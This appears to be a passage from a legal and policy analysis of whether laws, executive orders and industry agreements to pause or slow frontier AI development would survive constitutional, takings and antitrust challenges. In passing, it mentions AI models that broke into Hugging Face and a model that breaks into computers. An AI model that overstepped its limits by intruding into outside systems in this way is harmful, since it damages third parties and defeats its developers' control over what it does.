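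TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026) describes the remaining room for state regulation as narrow. Lyons argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. Courts might strike down even reporting requirements. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the judge who refused to suspend California's law on training data still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Any system for monitoring a pause would require companies to disclose far more than that law does.

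### Can Congress make AI research secret?

A research limit could forbid people to run certain experiments or publish what they find. Running an experiment on thousands of chips is conduct, much like training, but publishing a paper is plainly speech. An advance ban on publication is a prior restraint, which American judges tolerate less than any other kind of restriction. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court refused to allow it. The test lawyers usually use, taken from a concurring opinion in that case, is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

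The government's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive*. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge blocked publication, reasoning that a nuclear war could end all rights, including free speech. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

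Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger would justify the same treatment for AI, and wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The break-ins of summer 2026 give the government more evidence to show a judge, but they don't prove that publishing a particular paper would cause lasting damage.

Courts might uphold a narrow secrecy rule, such as one covering instructions for removing the safeguards from a model that can design pathogens. They probably wouldn't uphold a ban on publishing more efficient training methods, because any harm would depend on other people later using a method to build a dangerous model, which is hardly direct or immediate. Peter Barnett thinks a long halt would need limits on publishing such methods. Congress would still do better to restrict large experiments and leave papers alone, though some dangerous methods would then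 spread.

### When an idle data centre becomes a taking

Unlike a speech claim, a property claim under the Takings Clause usually can't stop the law, so it is a greater risk to the federal budget than to the pause. The owner of an idled data centre would sue the United States for money in the Court of Federal Claims, and the restriction would stay in force in the meantime.

If the government physically takes property, it must pay, whatever its reasons. In *Horne* (2015), the Supreme Court applied that rule to raisins that a federal programme required growers to hand over. Courts are more lenient towards a law that only restricts use. Hodges and La Fetra (2025), in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, quote the Court's test, which is whether the government "has physically taken property for itself or someone else" or has restricted the owner's ability to use it.

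*Lucas* (1992) created an exception for landowners who lose all economic use of their land. But in the same opinion, the Court said that owners of personal property, which would include chips, should know that new rules might make it worthless. Most other claims fall under *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York stopped a railway company from building a tower above Grand Central Terminal without having to compensate it. The Court weighed the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

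Suppose a company has just spent $40 billion on a data centre: $26 billion on chips that lose their value evenly over five years, and $14 billion on land, buildings and power equipment. Assume that capital costs 8% a year, that the site would sell for $4 billion if nobody could ever run AI there, and that a ban on training alone would cut its value by 15%.

| Order | Loss | Share of value | Likely result |
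|---|---|---|---|
| Idle permanently | $36 billion | 90% | A serious claim that could go either way |
| No training, but inference stays legal | $6 billion | 15% | The owner almost certainly loses |
| Idle for six months | $3.2 billion | 8% | The owner very probably loses |
| Idle for 32 months | $17 billion | 42% | The owner probably loses, but has a better case than a landowner would |
| Government removes the chips | Up to $26 billion | 65% | The government pays their market value |

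The owner would have to prove the value of the whole centre before and after the order, since courts don't usually let an owner count only the part that a rule affects. Even a 90% loss might not be enough. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard although the owner said his land had fallen from $800,000 to $60,000. A closer precedent comes from the Second World War, when the government ordered gold mines to shut so that miners would move to more useful work. In 1958 the Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

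The owner would reply that training was legal when it built the centre, and that one industry shouldn't have to pay to protect everyone. Companies that publicly promised to stop if their technology became unsafe would find it harder to claim that they never expected to have to stop. The government would describe its order as a safety rule, and judges have long let governments stop dangerous uses of property without compensating the owner.

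Temporary orders are safer from takings claims. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that courts would judge temporary data-centre freezes case by case. But land may recover its value when a freeze ends, while a chip that sits idle for 32 months has lost more than half its useful life, so a judge might find *Tahoe-Sierra* less applicable to chips.

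The draft treaty's other demands raise different claims. Moving chips to a monitored site looks more like the raisin case if the owner loses control of them. Keeping inspectors in a data centre all day might count as a physical occupation, although the Court has left room for safety inspections as a condition of a permit. If officials destroyed a model, its owner could argue that the model was a trade secret, which the law treats as property.

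In *RCM Hill LLC v. Hill County*, an early test, a company is seeking $100 million over a county's data-centre moratorium. According to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company argues that the moratorium is automatically a taking or, failing that, a taking under *Penn Central*.

### Prison for what a trait "could lead to"

The Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to limit prosecutors' discretion. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences based on crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, jurors would have to make a harder guess about whether a model's trait "could lead to" a kind of system that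 nobody has built.

The bill's list of traits gives its sponsors a reasonable defence against the objection that it is too vague. A developer whose model breaks into computers can hardly claim it had no warning, and the Supreme Court doesn't let people whose conduct a law clearly covers argue that the law is vague when applied to others. The bill also requires at least recklessness, which protects a developer who had no reason to suspect the trait. But this requirement helps less when experts sincerely disagree about which traits matter or how much acceleration counts as "greatly".

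A court could well uphold charges based on the clearest listed traits and refuse to enforce the general phrase. Congress could avoid much of the vagueness by tying each trait to a measured score and letting developers ask for a ruling before they train. A compute threshold is already clear, and an order that names a data centre leaves little doubt about what it covers. Limits on research are the most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because judges require laws that affect speech to be clearer than other laws.

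### What a president could do without Congress

In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to stop AI training would therefore need a statute. The major questions doctrine makes old statutes harder to use, because an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a question of vast economic or political importance. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* calls society's response to frontier AI "the very epitome" of such a question.

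The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) among the most promising relevant laws. It adds that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

**Emergency powers.** IEEPA lets a president block or prohibit the use of property during a declared emergency. That wording fits a training halt better than it fit President Trump's tariffs, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026). But as the decision sets out, the threat must come largely from abroad, and the law covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The law is a poor fit for an American company training on American chips, even if some of its shareholders are foreign. Three of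 the six justices in the majority said that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought they didn't need the doctrine to decide the case, so its reach in an AI emergency is unsettled.

**The Defense Production Act** lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials and facilities. Mark and Scher think it might let officials collect information about large training runs or make cloud companies favour approved customers. They and the Mercatus Center agree that the law exists to secure supplies, not to regulate AI. A president might use it to claim chips for military work, leaving fewer for commercial training, but an order to leave chips idle would be much harder to defend.

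**Export controls.** The government has already tried these. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Commerce issued the order through a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence, as it had often done for chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

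Its legal basis was shaky. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that export law applies most clearly to model weights, but a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives them. Officials had not traditionally treated such use as an export, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the law to cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, then applied it to foreigners everywhere. The government could answer that people can use a model's replies to copy its abilities, or that dangerous replies are controlled technology.

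A customer sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew it a week later, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, the order had taken two leading models off the market for over two weeks. Its effect also spread to OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order acted as a threat to every frontier developer.

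A president can delay a release on doubtful legal authority if companies would rather negotiate than sue. That is less likely to work for a long halt to training, which would give companies much more reason to sue. Judges will sometimes block government action against an AI company even when officials invoke security. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction in the dispute, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

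A new statute would give an agency the authority to act, but the agency could still be slow. Mark and Scher calculate that a major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment, and up to another 90 days in review. The steps they list for approving a new questionnaire add up to 268 days. Congress can exempt an AI agency from much of this process. A company would normally be entitled to a hearing before losing its licence, but courts have let officials act before a hearing in emergencies since at least 1908, when the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled food.

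### State limits and the right to compute

States can regulate AI unless a valid federal law displaces their laws, and a presidential order alone can't do that. Congress declined to block state AI laws when the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. The Standing (2025) describes how President Trump's December 2025 order instead used federal lawsuits and conditions on grants to discourage these laws.

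Hung (2026) examines whether such a moratorium would violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to refrain from passing a law. Congress can still regulate companies directly, or give them a federal right that overrides state restrictions. A federal law that set national rules for developers could therefore override state training limits, while an order to the states to stop legislating would be easier to challenge in court.

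A state's stated reasons can matter too. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had acted on economic grounds, even though federal law left radiation safety to the federal government. If Congress took over AI safety in the same way, a state that froze data centres to protect its water or electricity supply would have a stronger case than one that did so to prevent human extinction.

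The Constitution also stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it far more than the local benefits justify. Courts would probably uphold a freeze that applies equally to local and out-of-state builders. A state rule on models trained elsewhere is more doubtful, though in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even if the pigs were raised in other states.

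Careless drafting may be a bigger danger for local governments. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) analysed 348 texts of local moratoriums on infrastructure such as data centres and found that 59% did not define the use they restricted. Fewer than a quarter contained the findings that courts expect. Vorys, a law firm, says that takings claims grow stronger when a government keeps extending a temporary freeze.

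Some legislators want to give developers a legal "right to compute". In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass such a law, which requires government limits on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts would therefore apply something close to strict scrutiny to limits on a Montana data centre, and its owner wouldn't have to show that computing is speech. A county there would struggle to defend a blanket freeze on large computers, but could argue that a rule about noise or water doesn't restrict computing at all.

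Montana's law wouldn't protect anyone from a training limit set by Congress, because federal law overrides state law and training above the limit would no longer be a lawful purpose. The state's legislature could also repeal it. The law would mainly stop slowdowns that begin with a state or county, and give companies a safer place to build when other states restrict them.

### Which challenge threatens which restriction

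The table ranks the legal challenges by how likely they are to block a restriction or make it very expensive. The rankings are judgements, since almost none of the challenges has a direct precedent.

| Restriction | Greatest threat | Next | Least | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit passed by Congress | Speech | Takings | Vagueness | Upheld, with little or no compensation if inference continues |
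| Research limit passed by Congress | Speech | Vagueness | Takings | Limits on large experiments may survive; broad bans on publication fail |
| Order to idle chips under a new law | Takings | Lack of a hearing | Speech | Upheld, but a long order could cost billions |
| Prison for a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Vagueness | Speech | Takings | Survives only for clearly defined traits |
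| Any of these by the president alone | Lack of authority | Speech, for research; takings, for chips | Vagueness | Struck down if a company sues, though perhaps after weeks or months |
| State or local building freeze | Limits in state law, including a right to compute | Takings | Interstate commerce | Often upheld if short and well drafted |

Congress can state that each part of a law should survive without the others, so that the weakest part doesn't bring down the rest. But if a pause depended on keeping research secret, a court could strike down the secrecy rules and leave the limit on training in force. The limit would then become steadily less effective as methods improved.

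### Europe and the treaties

European judges would ask whether a restriction pursues a legitimate aim, whether it can achieve that aim, whether a milder rule would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, business, expression and scientific research, but lets legislators limit all of them if the limits pass those tests. A training limit that exempts existing models would be easier to defend than an order to switch off every chip.

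European courts are also more willing to uphold restrictions when the science is uncertain. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed before anyone had proved that this use made human infections harder to treat, though the court said that a purely hypothetical risk would not be enough. In Britain, judges can declare that an Act of Parliament violates human rights but can't strike it down, so the British bill to ban superintelligence would be less vulnerable in court than the American one.

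Germany's nuclear phase-out shows what a European ban might cost. The Constitutional Court upheld most of it in 2016 but ruled that the government owed the power companies some compensation for lost investments and output. The Swedish company Vattenfall had also brought a claim under an investment treaty. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion to settle the disputes, and the phase-out went ahead.

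Trade law would matter most if a country blocked foreign models or chips. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow measures necessary to protect human life, and measures a country considers necessary for its essential security in wartime or another international emergency. The security exception has limits, and in 2022 a WTO panel rejected the United States' use of it to defend steel tariffs. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeals body has had no judges for years, so the ruling had little practical effect.

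Some investment treaties have no security exception, and where one exists, it may cover only part of a measure. After India cancelled a satellite contract, a tribunal accepted in 2016 that security justified taking back 60% of the radio spectrum but found that India had expropriated the rest. A foreign investor in an idled data centre might likewise recover some of its money without getting the chips switched back on.

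An international agreement to slow AI could settle many of these trade disputes in advance, but it couldn't remove the free speech problem in the United States, because the Supreme Court has held since 1957 that a treaty can't override the Bill of Rights. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to keep certain AI research secret, an American scientist could still go to court for the right to publish it.

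## Can AI companies lawfully agree to slow down together?

AI companies that agree among themselves to limit training could be breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to decide together how much to produce. Customers have already sued four AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Courts would probably uphold the same limit if Congress imposed it on every developer.

### Why each company waits for the others

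Senior staff who signed the July statement on pacing said that competitive pressure kept any one laboratory from slowing alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would each be worth $100 billion to their owners if both raced. If both slowed, each would lose $10 billion in profit but gain safety that its owners valued at $20 billion, so each would be worth $110 billion. If only one slowed, it would be worth $30 billion and its rival $160 billion. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would rather slow down together.

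Sellers face the same problem over prices. They would all like to charge more, but each gains by undercutting the rest. Antitrust law exists largely to stop them from solving that problem by agreement, which is why lawyers worry about a joint pause.

Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Nicholas Felstead, 2026) notes that Anthropic also expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies sometimes stop alone for a short time. OpenAI paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has its 14-day wait. A halt of many months would set a company back much further, and no company has offered one unless its rivals also halt.

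### Output limits and the per se rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. In most cases they apply the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. But some agreements are so reliably harmful that courts treat them as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. This usually applies when competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

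Frontier developers mainly produce new and better models, so a joint promise to stop training or delay releases looks like an agreement to limit output. The government has treated slower innovation as an antitrust problem before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The case settled, so no court decided whether such an agreement was illegal per se.

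Someone who proves an antitrust injury can collect three times the loss, and each company in the agreement can be liable for the whole amount. Violations can also be crimes, and individuals can get up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for secret price-fixing and similar schemes, so executives who openly agreed to pause for safety would probably face only civil suits.

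Judges sometimes apply the rule of reason even to an output limit. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to a limit on televised college football games because teams can't have a sport at all unless they agree on some rules, but the Court still found the limit unlawful. Developers could also point out that courts have no experience with AI pauses, since judges give inexperience as another reason for avoiding the per se rule. The comparison with sport helps developers less because they already make and sell models without agreeing to pause.

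### When competition itself is the danger

Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be able to defend a pause by arguing that it makes people safer, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and defendants couldn't ask a judge to decide otherwise for their industry.

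A developer who defends a pause by saying that the AI race is too dangerous makes much the same argument. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the developers' customers. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in the scale of the harm.

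Developers might do better to present the pause as a product standard, because courts often judge industry safety standards under the rule of reason. The engineers suppressed price bidding on every project, whether or not a low bid led to bad work, whereas a rule against releasing models that fail a safety test would restrict only the dangerous ones. This argument is weaker if a company must also stop work on models that haven't failed a test, as the best-known proposal for a joint pause would require.

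### Alaga and Schuett's four versions

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published that proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
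3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to follow these steps. The assessments of legal risk below are Felstead's.

| Version | What holds developers to it | Antitrust risk |
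|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because a court could treat it as an output limit and condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Considerable, though developers could argue for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | Legislation or regulation | Little or none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

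A voluntary pause is lawful even if every company makes the same choice, as long as each decides alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to show an agreement. But if an executive phoned a rival and offered to stop if the rival did, and both then stopped, a jury could infer an agreement.

The shared auditor is meant to avoid a contract between rivals, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Courts can also infer an agreement among competitors from their separate contracts with the same party. In 2000 an appeals court upheld a finding against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one by one to limit sales to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker had agreed on the understanding that its rivals would too. Developers would have the same reason to sign with the auditor. They could answer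 that the auditor is independent, uses objective tests and gains nothing from a pause, none of which was true of Toys "R" Us.

The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court. Each company needs a firm commitment from the others, notice when a model fails, some way to check that rivals have stopped, and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff has to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were, and a written contract with inspections would prove both. Companies could lower their legal risk by leaving these features out, but then they would have little reason to trust one another.

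The SAFE AI Act would remove this conflict if it became law, because developers could obey any growth limits set under it without agreeing on anything among themselves. They may also lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of government since 1961. But they can't privately agree to start the pause while they wait for Congress to vote.

Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt agreements between competitors from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices and gone along with it. The voluntary White House accord would therefore give little protection to companies that used it to agree on a limit to the pace of AI development.

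### The lawsuit of 18 September 2026

Six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and seeks triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

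The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement openly, whereas price-fixing plaintiffs usually look for secret emails. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) sets out their account. Amodei proposed industry-wide limits on the morning of 12 September, and within about an hour Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman then agreed on the need for pacing and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed Amodei's essay. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 15 September it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement and a working group that they say had met regularly since then.

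The plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of inventing the danger. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and object only to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

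The evidence of an agreement looks weak. Agreeing with a rival's essay is not a promise to train more slowly, and nobody named a limit. The first step of Amodei's plan, which Altman accepted, is to let outside evaluators into the company, which may delay a release but doesn't set a pace for development. The reported working group could be more damaging evidence, depending on what its members discussed.

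The plaintiffs also have trouble showing that they lost anything. Their subscriptions cost the same as before, so they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they paid the old price for a product that was improving more slowly than it should have been. They concede that the effect hadn't yet reached any product when they sued. If it does, the damages could be manageable for the companies. If 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month for a service that a slowdown made 10% less valuable, they would lose $240 million a year, or $720 million after tripling, which is less than half of what Anthropic paid authors over pirated books. An injunction could matter more, because it might bar the companies from working together on pacing at all.

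By early October, no judge had ruled on the claims or allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

### Who could grant a waiver?

In the same September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between laboratories or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI welcomed a federal safety framework but didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. The plaintiffs' reading of Amodei's request is harsh, since a careful company ought to ask whether something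 is lawful.

Altman is probably right about most safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold joint testing and the sharing of incident reports. A federal law on joint research already guarantees that courts will judge many such projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government risk only single damages. Lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than one might think from the argument over a waiver. But the research law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it wouldn't reliably cover a pause, and Amodei has good reason to want protection if the companies discuss how fast to develop AI.

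Federal officials can't fully protect AI companies that agree to slow down from antitrust suits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can promise not to sue, but subscribers and state attorneys general can sue anyway, and only Congress can take away their federal claims. The Defense Production Act comes close to providing full protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the members a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to organise medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to stop production would invite a legal challenge, and this administration is unlikely to try.

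Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of the industry also distrust the request, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

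Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation but nearly as wary of an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of experts whether competing firms that slow down for safety need special protection. The most common answer was that they need no exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert was confident that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another said that *Professional Engineers* arguably stops courts from weighing safety against competition at all, and that agencies have no expertise in doing so. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. Another preferred that the government regulate frontier AI directly.

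The agencies have a chance to give that guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) describes them as working on an update in July. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create safe harbours, which are categories of conduct they would treat as lawful, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The investment firm a16z (2026), whose founders helped fund Leading the Future, supported safe harbours for testing models and sharing information about misuse. But it wanted any exchange of future output or innovation plans to remain "highly suspect", and companies can't plan a joint pause without exchanging those plans.

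### What an exemption could cost customers

An exemption could raise prices. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models, and companies that no longer fear being overtaken keep prices 10% higher than competition would allow. Customers would lose $10 billion a year, or about $30 for each American. Charles Jones values preventing one expected death at about $10 million, so by his measure $10 billion would be worth paying to prevent 1,000 expected deaths. A pause would meet that standard if it cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by one in 340,000.

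If a pause makes AI even slightly safer, higher prices are a weak reason to oppose it. The danger is that companies would use an antitrust exemption to raise prices without making AI any safer. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code, saying that plastic was a fire risk. The Supreme Court later refused to shield them from an antitrust claim. With a broad exemption, the leading AI companies could do something similar by writing a test that their own models pass and a newcomer's fails.

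Companies might also abuse an exemption even if they didn't plan to at the start. Engineers who meet every week to check on a pause will learn when rivals plan to release models and which customers they expect to serve. Their companies could then avoid competing for the same customers without agreeing to.

Congress could reduce these risks by drafting the exemption narrowly. Felstead would amend the research law to permit a pause only when a specific danger triggers it, and only through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. A separate draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance about frontier risks, while letting the Justice Department and FTC ask a court to stop abuses. The bill would presumably protect a company that warns others that a model failed a test, but perhaps not a promise to stop training in response. Felstead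 thinks a law requiring everyone to stop at set thresholds would be cleaner, though less likely to pass soon.

### European competition law

The European Union's main rule on agreements between competitors, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is more explicit than the Sherman Act. It prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a technology that would have protected people. AI companies would say they were holding back one that might hurt people, but they too would be limiting technical development.

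European law also gives companies a clearer way to defend such an agreement. The agreement can be lawful if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, some benefits to society count if the people who gain substantially overlap with the product's customers. Developers could argue that ChatGPT's users would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe along with everyone else. They would have more trouble showing that the agreement doesn't eliminate competition if all the leading companies stopped at once.

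European competition law automatically exempts research partnerships between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, wants the United States to adopt the same threshold, but the leading AI companies together would probably exceed it. The European exemption also doesn't cover agreements to limit output. An exemption from Congress wouldn't bind the European Commission, so American developers that sell in Europe would need to satisfy both American and European law.
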